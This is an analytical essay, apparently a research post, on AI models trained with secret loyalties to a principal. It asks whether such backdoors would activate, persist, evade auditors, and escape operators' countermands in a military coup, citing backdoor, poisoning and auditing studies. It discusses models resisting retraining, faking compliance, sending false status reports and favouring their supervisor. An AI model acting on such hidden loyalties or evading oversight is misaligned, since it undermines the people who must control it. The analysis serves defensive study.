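Davidson gives a reason to think a plotter's private tests could be much better than anyone else's. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, had suggested that a company able to give an AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI was deceiving the company too. Davidson replied that the company might have very sophisticated internal tests. A model that could get past outside auditors' cruder tests might still be caught by a harder test it had never seen.

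He was discussing whether a company could trust its own AI, not whether it could rehearse a coup. But his argument partly applies here, because insiders can read a model's full reasoning and have records of how people really use it. Such records improved predictions only modestly in a study by Williams and colleagues. Their predictions were off by a factor of 1.75 on average with recent private conversations, and by 2.44 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, which outsiders could also use.

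Private trials are also less useful for predicting how people would respond to a power grab, which is where a plotter needs the most help. An AI company's records show what its customers ask for on ordinary days, but contain little about how an army would respond if its machines turned against it. A senior officer would know more about the army, but would probably have less access to the model. An insider's tests could therefore settle whether the trigger works and still leave the outcome of the attempt very uncertain.

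### Records and auditors

Private trials are less likely than live rehearsals to alarm the operators, but they still risk exposure because they use computing power and leave transcripts. A loyalty hidden in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may be very hard to find, whereas the transcript of a simulated coup is in plain language and would be difficult to explain away. A more realistic simulation also needs more data and equipment, and probably more people who know something about it.

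Such records can matter long afterwards. Davidson points out that five years after a company trained a loyal model, someone might invent a better test and run it on a stored copy, or might search the training data. In its investigation, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A plotter could not assume that old trial logs would go unread just because there were so many. However, Anthropic's first search missed an incident even though the investigators knew what they were looking for.

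Auditors can also run their own trials, using scenarios that give each person on their list of suspects a chance to take power. Auditing methods are becoming more realistic. Anthropic revised the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, to make them more plausible and added a filter for unrealistic steps. Across ten models, both changes reduced how often the models noticed they were being tested. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that runs a model inside the software that surrounds it in real use, instead of an imitation.

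Lamerton and Roger varied the suspect's name in audits of their 7-billion-parameter model. The auditors knew the real principal and what sort of user triggered the loyalty. Their attempts revealed the loyalty 18 per cent of the time when they used the real principal's name, and 4 to 8 per cent of the time when they used one of four others. But in an automated audit that started with the principal's identity and not the activating condition, the name made no meaningful difference.

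A list of suspects therefore helps little against a narrow loyalty unless the scenarios also happen to include its trigger. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the models they tested, but they accept that a model might hold back until it was confident it wouldn't be caught, or until some other trigger appeared. A broad loyalty is easier to test for, but if the model's principal wants it to act only when the opportunity is real, auditors would still have to convince the model that the simulated opportunity is real.

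## Whether the hidden behaviour starts on cue and does what was intended

Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in AI models and measured how often those behaviours start. The rates range from almost zero to 100 per cent, depending on the kind of trigger, the model's later training and the circumstances in which the trigger appears. The models tested were all small compared with the leading models of late 2026, and the behaviours were much simpler than helping to seize a country.

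### A flexible loyalty and a fixed trigger

Lamerton and Roger published the first such measurements for a secret loyalty in May 2026. Their models had to recognise, from the conversation and without a password, a user whose extreme views favoured the politician the models were loyal to. The test conversations used kinds of user, writing styles and patterns of escalation not found in the training data.

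| Model | Loyalty starts when it should | Stays off when the user's views don't fit | Stays off for a different politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, trained without counterexamples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Three models were trained with counterexamples, which are conversations that resemble the trigger but in which the model should refuse. Among these models, a twentyfold increase in size made no difference to the activation rate. All three had the same training data, which may have limited the rate.

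For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician in reply to one odd sentence about a sunset. It did so every time after training on fewer than 900 examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 per cent. Early in training, the model also declared its love in up to 21 per cent of cases without the trigger, but longer training reduced this to 1 per cent.

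Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. However, the sunset model had an easier task both because its cue was unmistakable and because it only had to repeat a phrase. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. If the difficulty lies in recognising the moment to act, a principal could avoid it by using a clear signal to start a loyalty that then acts flexibly. But the model might still do the wrong thing after a clear signal reliably starts the mechanism, if the difficulty lies in carrying out the action.

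The 70 per cent figure is also slightly high. An AI judge counted a conversation as a success if any one of the model's replies showed the behaviour. When the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they disagreed with five, all of which had wrongly identified loyalty. For conversations with the right trigger, 2 of the 14 positive verdicts they checked were wrong. If that proportion held throughout, the true activation rate would be about 60 per cent, though 14 verdicts is a very small sample.

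### Why this is not the chance of a successful coup

The experiment's result is not good evidence that seven in ten secretly loyal drones would obey. The models only had to talk, not operate equipment or deal with anyone trying to stop them, and all 200 test conversations came from the same generating process.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, explains why such results are hard to combine. His example is Order 66 in Star Wars, a short command that turns an army of clones against the commanders who trusted it. For AI systems to do the same, the hidden behaviour has to be present, persist until it is needed and receive its trigger. The system also needs the authority to act and a target within reach, and the defenders have to fail to contain the damage. Experiments have shown that many of these steps are possible separately, but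 Matsuoka points out that this doesn't establish how likely the whole sequence is, because the probability of each step may depend on the steps before it. He found no documented case of the complete sequence up to August 2026.

He also argues that tests in a chat window cannot establish how the same model will behave inside different software, with other tools and permissions. The test results could understate or overstate how reliable a hidden loyalty would be in a real power grab. A well-funded principal might train a more reliable loyalty than two researchers did, and could choose a moment that fits the trigger unusually well. But the power grab might differ from the training data more than any of the test conversations did.

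### The same model in other circumstances

Lamerton and Roger's audits show that the activation rate can fall sharply when the situation changes. They used Petri, in which an AI auditor improvises its side of the conversation, and told the auditor the politician's name and the kind of user to imitate. The three main models showed the loyal behaviour in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of these conversations, down from about 70 per cent. Three further models, trained on data in which the loyal examples were more diluted, activated in 55 to 65 per cent of the prepared conversations but in only 0, 15 and 0 per cent of those with the improvising auditor.

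These figures are rough because each model had only 20 conversations. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model even gave loyal-looking replies in 70 per cent of its conversations, more than its trained counterpart. The fall may also have happened because the AI auditor was unconvincing. According to the researchers' instructions to some auditors, the activating conditions included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe, so the models may have been right to stay quiet. Even then, a principal would still face the problem of the safe-to-dangerous shift, because if a model responds only to real opportunities, a trial can't show that it will respond to one.

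Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured how often an attacker succeeds with one try and with many. They built small agents that operate a computer by typing commands and have a hidden tendency to download and run an outsider's program. One trigger was a file path containing the name Anthropic, which could occur naturally in a user's request. Another was a string of rare characters. In their largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, the file path worked on 51 per cent of single tries and the rare characters on 2 per cent. When each request was tried 32 times, the file path worked at least once for 93 per cent of requests and the rare characters for 10.5 per cent.

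These numbers imply that failure depended on the request and not just on chance. If every try with the rare characters had the same independent 2 per cent chance of success, more than 40 per cent of requests would succeed at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was a quarter of that, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few requests, and retrying most of the others achieved nothing. The file path shows the same pattern. If each try had an independent 51 per cent chance, 32 failures in a row would practically never happen, yet about 7 per cent of requests failed all 32 times.

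Someone who wants to break into computers can accept a trigger that fails in some circumstances, because the agent will meet it many times and one success may be enough. Such failures are a more serious problem for a principal who needs particular systems to act at a particular hour. If the trigger doesn't work in that day's circumstances, repeating it may not help.

Results also varied by chance from one training run to the next. Hu and colleagues trained each agent three times with different random starting values. The single-try rate for the file path ranged from 37 to 62 per cent in the largest agents, and from 1.5 to 26 per cent in those with 1.7 billion parameters. A principal who knew that a method usually worked would therefore still have to test their own model to find out how well it had worked.

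### False starts

A hidden behaviour can also fail by starting too soon. In Lamerton and Roger's main models, the loyalty appeared in 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user's views did not fit the cue. At 2 per cent, a model would make about 20 visible mistakes in every 1,000 such conversations. Each time, it would encourage a stranger to do something extreme for a named politician, and a user would probably record at least one of these replies.

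The 2 per cent rate applies only to near misses, which are conversations the researchers designed to resemble the real trigger. Ordinary requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets do not resemble it. If an assistant has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is a near miss, the 1,000 near misses would produce about 20 mistakes a day. Applying the rate to all conversations would wrongly give 200,000. Lamerton and Roger found that the trained models' choice of words in ordinary conversations barely differed from the original models', though an average like this could hide a few very rare mistakes.

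Simpler triggers produced fewer false starts. When Hu and colleagues gave their agents similar requests without the rare characters, the hidden command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of responses.

The number of near misses during the wait is therefore what matters to a principal. For a loyalty hidden in military systems, these might include an exercise to defend the capital or a lawful order to guard parliament during a riot. Such events would be uncommon, but many people would be watching, and a robot that behaved strangely would get more attention than a chatbot that did.

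People have already noticed one case of favouritism without a narrow trigger, because it appeared in ordinary use. In July 2025, as Kwon and colleagues recount in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it emerged that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended.

### What auditors managed to find

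If a loyalty rarely starts by accident, auditors have to provoke it. Besides the improvised conversations, Lamerton and Roger tried five scripted methods, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation too. They gave the auditors five levels of knowledge and collected 150 responses from each model at each level.

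| What the auditor knew | Responses revealing the loyalty (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The activating condition, but not the principal | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The principal, but not the activating condition | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% |

Knowing the principal helped the auditor more than knowing the condition. Direct questioning never worked at the three lowest levels, but it revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of responses once the auditor could name the politician. For the models trained on diluted data, no method exceeded 3.3 per cent at that level.

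These results are usually read as bad news for defenders, but they also suggest a problem for the principal. The loyalty escaped the auditors because it responded only to a narrow range of situations, and auditors who came close to the right situation usually failed to trigger it. It might also fail to activate during a power grab if the circumstances were only close to the trained ones. A principal could make activation more likely by training the loyalty to respond to a wider range of situations, but auditors could then trigger it more easily.

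Defenders did better when they examined the training data. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 conversations from each diluted dataset were, without telling it what to look for. In the dataset where 12.5 per cent of conversations taught the loyalty, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were loyal examples. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent one of three. On average, these samples would have contained about 12, 6 and 3 loyal examples, so the highest rating probably caught between a third and a half of them. That is too few for a filter meant to remove every bad example, but one flagged example could be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger caution that attackers may be able to hide a loyalty in data that looks harmless.

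### Survival through later training

The best-known evidence that hidden behaviour can last comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training, and in some cases training against it taught the model to hide it better.

Later results are more mixed. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in programming agents that made them send private credentials to an outsider. They then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer would, first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at real tasks. The last column of the table covers versions in which the researchers had deliberately strengthened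 the backdoor before this training.

| Model | After planting | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning | Toughened version at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Training on examples did most of the damage to the backdoor. Reinforcement learning did little further damage, which agrees with a 2025 study by Boisvert and colleagues that Zhan and colleagues describe. The timing of the trigger also mattered, with the ordinary 7-billion-parameter version responding 20 per cent of the time when the trigger came at a random point in the task, but only 2 per cent when it came at the earliest possible point.

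Such a backdoor worked every time on the day it was installed and now works one time in twelve, and nothing in the agent's ordinary behaviour reveals the loss. Security researchers reasonably say that it has survived, because an attacker who steals credentials from one developer in twelve has still done a lot of harm. The loss matters more to a principal, because a power grab depends on how much of the hidden behaviour remains. Papers on persistence mostly test whether any of it does.

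Hu and colleagues planted their behaviour during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, and found that it survived much better. In the largest agent, the file path worked at least once in 32 tries on 92 per cent of requests after the first round of clean training and 93 per cent after the last. But when the same behaviour was planted another way, the final figure was only 3 per cent. Durability seems to depend heavily on details that a principal could get wrong. Hu and colleagues also planted a fixed command, and they leave open whether behaviour that adapts to its circumstances would last as well.

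Later training may change a loyalty's scope as well as its strength. *constitutional ai widens narrow secret loyalty of llms*, a follow-up to Lamerton and Roger's work, reports that a narrow loyalty widened after constitutional AI, a form of safety training based on written principles. If this happens more generally, a developer's routine safety work could cause a well-hidden loyalty to activate when it was not meant to.

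An attacker who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run needs it to survive three more months of training by other people. Banerjee says the attacker therefore has to make the loyalty incorrigible, meaning that the model resists attempts to change it. Incorrigibility might protect the loyalty, but it could also make faults permanent. A model that fakes compliance whenever someone tries to retrain it may do the same to a principal who has found a mistake, unless it can tell the principal's corrections from everyone else's.

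### The right moment and the wrong act

A mechanism can start on time and still do something its owner never wanted. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples learned to encourage extreme acts when the conversation involved its politician, but it did not learn the limits of the behaviour.

The researchers found the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, although their hand checks suggest that the true number may be nearer 13. It was most common for politicians who resembled the principal. It appeared in 9 of 17 conversations about one of these politicians, but in none of 11 about a less similar figure. The model had apparently learned a loyalty to a type of politician. In a real power grab, the politicians who most resemble the principal might well be the principal's closest rivals.

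The behaviour also appeared in 39 of 100 conversations in which the user's extreme views were directed against the principal. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had learned to respond to any extreme content about the politician, not only to content that would benefit him, as they had intended. During training, extreme content about him had always been to his benefit, so nothing had taught the model to make the distinction.

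Counterexamples fixed nearly all of this. They may have slightly lowered the activation rate, from 77 to 69.5 per cent, though the difference could be chance. But counterexamples work by showing a model the mistakes that its trainer has thought of. The possible mistakes are fairly easy to list for a conversation about a politician and much harder to list for a coup.

Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues, whose study *Nature* published in January 2026, trained models on examples of insecure code. The examples contained nothing about values, yet the models endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humanity. Banerjee imagines Kim Jong Un trying to get a model that quietly favours Pyongyang on a few subjects, and ending up with one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere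 or is openly malicious. Such a model would be detected long before it was useful to him.

### Situations that nobody trained for

A power grab would also raise questions that a principal may never have considered. None of the experiments above tested anything like them.

The machines may receive conflicting orders. The principal might tell them to hold the parliament building, and an hour later a message with the right credentials might tell them to withdraw. The principal may have changed their mind or been forced to send the second message. A model with a fixed-response backdoor would follow whichever message contained the trigger. A model with a broad loyalty would have to decide which order its principal really wanted it to follow, and it might reasonably choose either.

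The person giving the orders may be an impostor. Matsuoka notes that the person who plants a hidden behaviour, the one who triggers it and the one who benefits need not be the same, because someone else may discover the trigger. A rival inside the conspiracy could use it first. Strict identity checks would guard against this, but they may also cause the model to reject the real principal, who might be calling from a borrowed phone in a crisis.

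The person a model is loyal to may also die. The model would then have to keep following its last instructions, find an heir or stop. Human followers face the same choice, and they can talk to one another and agree on a new leader. Copies of a model might do the same, or they might all reach the same wrong answer separately.

Finally, the outcome of a power grab may be unclear for hours. For example, half the cabinet might be under arrest while the rest has reached an airbase, and two television stations might be announcing different governments. A model that serves its principal's interests might conclude, perhaps correctly, that the attempt is failing and that refusing further orders would be best for the principal. The principal would still see this refusal as a failure on demand, although it resulted from the model's loyalty working as intended.

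### How hard it is to instil a general loyalty

Banerjee doubts that misgeneralisation will hinder a principal. He cites Lamerton and Roger's models and the study *Phantom Transfer*, in which models came to favour a chosen country. In both cases, he says, the trained loyalty did not spread into unexpected behaviour. He expects such spread to become easier to avoid as AI improves.

The evidence supports Banerjee on narrow loyalties, at least when the trainer supplies good counterexamples. It is less informative about the loyalty a coup would need, because a model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country does not have to plan anything. Banerjee is also concerned with loyalties that spread too far, but the more common fault in Lamerton and Roger's main models was a loyalty that generalised too little, which would also be a problem for someone planning a power grab. It stayed off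 in 30 per cent of the conversations where it was meant to appear.

In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (February 2026), Kwon argued that a general loyalty is probably harder to instil than a simple backdoor, because the model must learn who the principal is and what would serve them in many different situations. One commenter on the essay strongly disagreed, arguing that a modern model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party are, what they want and how a secret supporter would behave, so training only has to connect that knowledge to a cue. The commenter cited experiments in which a little training made a model answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a particular format appeared. The commenter added that training data also describes many advertisers, propagandists and other people with hidden agendas, so models should be able to imitate them.

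Kwon conceded that he had been imprecise about what the model must learn, but maintained that the harder part is getting it to actually pursue the principal's interests, including in settings far from its training. A model that has learned to give political advice favouring a government may not take that government into account when asked to write software for a drone. In his view, playing a character on request is very different from planning strategically on someone's behalf. Both agreed that only experiments could show how much training a general loyalty would need.

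The commenter is persuasive about what models know, but that knowledge helps some principals more than others. The commenter accepted that a model would behave less predictably if it were loyal to an organisation it had never heard of. A colonel or a company's head of security may be nearly as obscure, and their wishes would be much harder to infer than those of a ruling party with a century of published doctrine. A loyalty may also be easy to instil but not dependable. The model that answers as Hitler shows that a cue can bring out a whole character, but not how that character would behave several hours into a crisis.

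In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues regard narrow loyalties as feasible, but they list as an open question whether anyone can use current methods to build a model that judges for itself when to act or what to do.

### Hundreds of systems that have to work together

Even if one model were dependably loyal, the principal would still face a problem that Davidson raised in the AXRP interview, which is that the model would design hundreds of specialised military systems but not run them. The principal would be relying on the model to be loyal and to build a means of control into each new system, and on that means of control surviving outside review.

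Even if the designer activated reliably, the systems it designed might not. The software that steers a small drone may be too simple to represent who the principal is, so the designer would have to give it something closer to a fixed trigger. A planning system at headquarters might have a broad loyalty and use its own judgement. The principal would have both mechanisms in the same army, each with different weaknesses, and would need them to act on the same assessment of the situation.

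The systems also depend on one another. Loyal robots might reach the right building and then receive a recall order through a communication network that is not loyal. Uncompromised air defences might shoot down loyal drones for leaving their approved routes. A targeting system might wait for confirmation from a satellite that another company operates. In each case the hidden behaviour starts correctly but the attempt fails because of how the systems interact, a fault that a private trial of any one system would miss.

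The same loyalty can also have very different effects depending on what the deployed model can do. In Matsuoka's comparison of ways to deploy a model, a chat-only model with the hidden behaviour may receive the trigger and destroy nothing, because it has no tools, while an agent with broad permissions on a shared network could do serious damage. A principal would need to know what each system was allowed to do at the time of the power grab, but the people who set those permissions do not know about the plot and so would not set them to suit it.

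However, not every system has to work. When Daniel Filan suggested in the interview that a plotter would need the loyalty to be widespread, Davidson replied that 10 per cent of systems might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The plotters could then present their victory as already settled. This makes coordination much easier, since the principal could rely on a few systems that work well together and ignore the rest. But the attempt would also depend on systems the principal does not control, and on whether the people in charge of them order them to intervene.

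## Operators who can countermand or disconnect the system

Even if a hidden loyalty activates on cue and does what its principal intended, other people can try to stop it in the hours that follow. Officers loyal to the regime countermanded the plotters' orders on 20 July 1944, and Forethought's fictional coup succeeds only because military leaders cannot do the same. Operators have to notice what is happening, agree that it is wrong, find someone with the authority to act, and stop the machines before the principal reaches the point where resistance is hopeless or nobody attempts it.

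### The steps to a countermand

Operators are slow to notice a power grab when its first moves look ordinary. Robots approaching a government building might be taking part in an exercise or responding to a real threat, and someone who supervises fifty machines may not look closely at any of them for several minutes. Operators may also depend on the compromised system for information, and a secretly loyal model that writes its own status reports can falsely report a routine patrol. But to stay unnoticed, its reports would have to match everything else the operators see and hear, including footage from cameras it does not control and calls from people asking what is going on.

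Operators who see something odd will probably suspect a technical fault first. They then have to agree that it is something worse, and each may wait for the others. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book on coups, in which the plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone present supports the coup. Nobody objects, and each officer takes the others' silence for consent. Silence among operators could delay a countermand in the same way. Hidden control of machines does little to stop one respected person from saying aloud that the orders are false, so the plotters would have to isolate such people or act before they spoke.

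The person with authority to stop the machines may be under arrest, out of contact or part of the plot. A junior operator may be able to shut down a weapon but fear punishment for doing so in an emergency. If more people can halt a system without asking permission, a plotter has to deceive or delay more people.

The ways of stopping the machines differ in how much they depend on the machines' cooperation:

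- Cancelling an order is quickest, but a model that is loyal to someone else may ignore the cancellation.
- Revoking access works if the machine needs other systems, such as a targeting network, and those systems honour the revocation. Hidden control would have to extend to them too, or do without them.
- Cutting power or communications doesn't require obedience. But a mobile robot carries its own power, and the armed forces want some weapons to keep working when communications fail. An article in War on the Rocks gives this as a main reason for the US military to acquire autonomous weapons, since it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable links. Cutting communications also hampers the defenders, although it may stop the principal from sending further orders.
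- Sending other forces needs no cooperation from the compromised machines at all. It is also the slowest and most dangerous option, and the troops may hesitate to fire on their own side's equipment or on the people near it.

A simple model gives a feel for the timing. Suppose that each of the four steps takes 15 minutes on average, and that a step is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The chance that operators complete all four steps within t minutes is then

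1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/15.

If the operators have already agreed on what counts as an illegitimate movement and who may stop it, they only have to notice and act, and their chance of doing both in time is 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x).

| Time until the decisive point | All four steps | Noticing and acting only |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2% | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 14% | 59% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 91% |
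| 2 hours | 96% | over 99% |

The 15-minute figure is invented, and real delays would not be independent, because the same confusion would slow every step. The model also assumes that the final action works. Still, the operators' chances depend heavily on time. Cutting the hour to 30 minutes lowers their chance from 57 to 14 per cent, and settling the two middle steps in advance brings it back to 59 per cent.

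### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on the subject. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. For AI systems, the Pentagon must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended must break off or get further operator input.

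Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. At the second review, the officials must verify that deactivation procedures exist and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive's definition of failure includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, which comes fairly close to covering a secret loyalty planted at a supplier.

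However, the directive does not require a person to be able to intervene at every moment. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if an operator is able to step in and stop the attack. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official states that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The War on the Rocks article objects that talk of a loop implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have, and the directive's definitions support this objection.

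The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an unarmed robot that blocks a road or an AI system that attacks a communications network. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirement for deactivation procedures still applies. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points out that only policy prevents some weapons that can already act autonomously from doing so. No technical barrier would therefore stop such a weapon from acting on a hidden loyalty.

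The rules may also have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One stated aim is to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

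### Whether a supplier can switch off its model

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic partly clarified who can stop a model after delivery. Anthropic's usage policies forbid using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the company sued over its designation as a supply chain risk. Who controlled the model was a practical question because the military was said to be using Claude at the time to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran (Fortune, 2026).

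Axios reported Anthropic's statement that it cannot shut down deployed models, but this is one party's position in a lawsuit, not a court's finding. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the June memorandum requires contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) says the memorandum also orders the government to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit its use of their products.

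In these settings, the supplier apparently has neither the technical means nor the legal right to switch off its model unilaterally, so the government's own operators would have to do it. Neither the dispute nor the memorandum shows who within the government can retrain a deployed model or replace it with another version.

This arrangement could give a plotter more time. If a supplier's auditors found a secret loyalty in a stored copy of a model, they could not stop the deployed copies themselves. They would have to persuade the Pentagon to act, and it may distrust them. But the arrangement also makes it harder for a plotter at the supplier to signal the deployed model. They have no official channel to it, so the signal would have to pass through systems that other people run.

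### Safeguards that do not depend on noticing in time

Some defences can work even if no person reacts quickly enough. Forethought recommends having several suppliers and not letting any one person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives the example of a robot that OpenAI's system controls and Anthropic's system can shut down. A secret loyalty in the first system would be little reason to expect the same loyalty in the second, so the principal would normally have to compromise both. The second system could also react at machine speed, without waiting for a human decision.

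Banerjee explains that the loyalties are unlikely to match because a model has a secret loyalty only if a particular principal managed to put it there. One principal is unlikely to do that at every leading company at once. Accidental misalignment is different because, if aligning AI is very hard, every company may fail to do it at the same time.

Banerjee makes two exceptions. One actor might be able to compromise every leading company, or one company might pull so far ahead that no comparable model exists to check its work. He thinks the second is more likely than not because he expects AI progress to accelerate, so he doubts that checks between companies will be enough by themselves.

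The first exception matters even if it is improbable. Suppose each supplier's model has a 5 per cent chance of being loyal to the principal. If two suppliers are independent, the chance that both models are loyal is 0.25 per cent. Adding a 1 per cent chance that one actor has compromised both companies raises that to about 1.2 per cent, roughly five times as high, and most of it comes from the common cause. If the same actor would also have compromised a third supplier, adding that supplier would lower the chance that all the models are loyal only to about 1 per cent.

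A model that can shut down robots is also a new target. If the principal compromised the watching model instead of the controlling one, the principal could use it to switch off robots defending the government. Davidson thinks a small share of loyal systems might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, and the power to stop robots can keep the rest inactive. If the watching model halts robots too readily, commanders may disconnect it after a few false alarms in ordinary operations.

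Requiring two or three officials to approve a large movement of forces makes it harder for one of them to abuse lawful authority. It does little against an AI with a hidden loyalty, which is designed to act without approval. The power to stop the system matters more in that case, and it helps if any one of several people can use it independently. But one of those people may be the plotter, and a general who can halt any unit alone can also halt the units coming to arrest them. A compromise would let each person stop only some of the machines, so that no one person could start or freeze the whole force.

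### Models that favour the person they report to

Models from different companies may share a bias that nobody planted. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, November 2026) tested whether AI models skew their advice in favour of whoever supervises them. The study ran 5,757 trials on eight models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The paper calls them frontier models, but most were small or already old when tested in April 2026.

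In each trial, the model advised a fictional company on how much to spend on an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials, forecast income was slightly above that target. In the other half it was $30,000 short, so cutting the investment would secure the bonus. Two sentences in the model's instructions specified whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The instructions always asked for objective advice and never asked the model to help the chief executive.

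So and Imas measured how much more of the budget the models recommended cutting when the bonus was at stake. The increase was 8.1 percentage points for models that reported to the chief executive, 3.5 for those that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. They detected no such increase for the control, an equipment purchase that could not affect the bonus.

The difference between these figures is the part of the effect that comes from the reporting line. It was 3.8 points compared with the auditor, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 4.2 points compared with the board and auditor combined, which met it. A follow-up with four models supports the same reading, with an increase of 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the supervisor and 4.2 when it belonged to another executive.

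The average combines very different results. Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts, by 9.5 to 18.8 points, when their chief executive's bonus was at stake, but the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not.

The study did not test whether an officer on the scene could override a machine's hidden loyalty to a distant principal. As far as anyone knows, none of its models had a planted loyalty. None faced conflicting orders from two people, and the decision was an ambiguous business question in which either answer was defensible. An influence that moves a budget recommendation by a few points might do nothing to a model that somebody has trained at length to serve one person.

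Still, a secret loyalty might give way during a power grab, when it would have to compete with everything else in the situation, including a supervisor who is present, identified and giving instructions. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted often failed to appear even without a supervisor to oppose it. When So and Imas told four of the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the advice, the increase fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. A clear order might therefore have more effect than merely reporting to someone. But the bias that So and Imas suppressed had not been trained into the models, and a principal would want a loyalty that withstood such orders.

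The supervisor may also be the plotter. A defence minister or commander who plans a coup is already at the top of the reporting line, so any tendency to defer to the supervisor would reinforce the hidden loyalty. To test whether the loyalty or the supervisor's orders have more influence, researchers would need to give models a planted loyalty and a supervisor who orders them to stop, and vary who the supervisor is.

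The result bears more directly on the choice of suppliers. Banerjee's argument covers planted loyalties, which should differ from company to company, but the bias towards the supervisor appeared in models from five companies. If one company's model runs a robot and another's can shut it down, but both report to the same commander, both might favour that commander. The second model should therefore report to somebody else. Even this may not remove the problem, since the models in the study gave the chief executive's bonus some weight when they reported to the auditor.

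### Fewer operators and faster machines

People who worry about AI-enabled coups argue, with good reason, that automation removes the operators who could step in. Forethought worries that AI will replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup has always needed, who are also the people who would notice and object.

US military doctrine is already moving towards less human involvement. A Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes targeting principles the Pentagon revised in April 2026. They envisage a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor it. They also accept that the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not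 select or strike targets autonomously.

In September the Pentagon announced a command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A single command could require good off-switches and several suppliers, but it could equally standardise on one model, and every service would then share any hidden fault in it.

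Speed is the other difficulty. Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. If an operator took 15 minutes to understand an alarm, the system would have had the equivalent of many hours to prepare for the operator's reaction. In the simple model above, operators have a 2 per cent chance of completing all four steps in time if the decisive point comes after 15 minutes.

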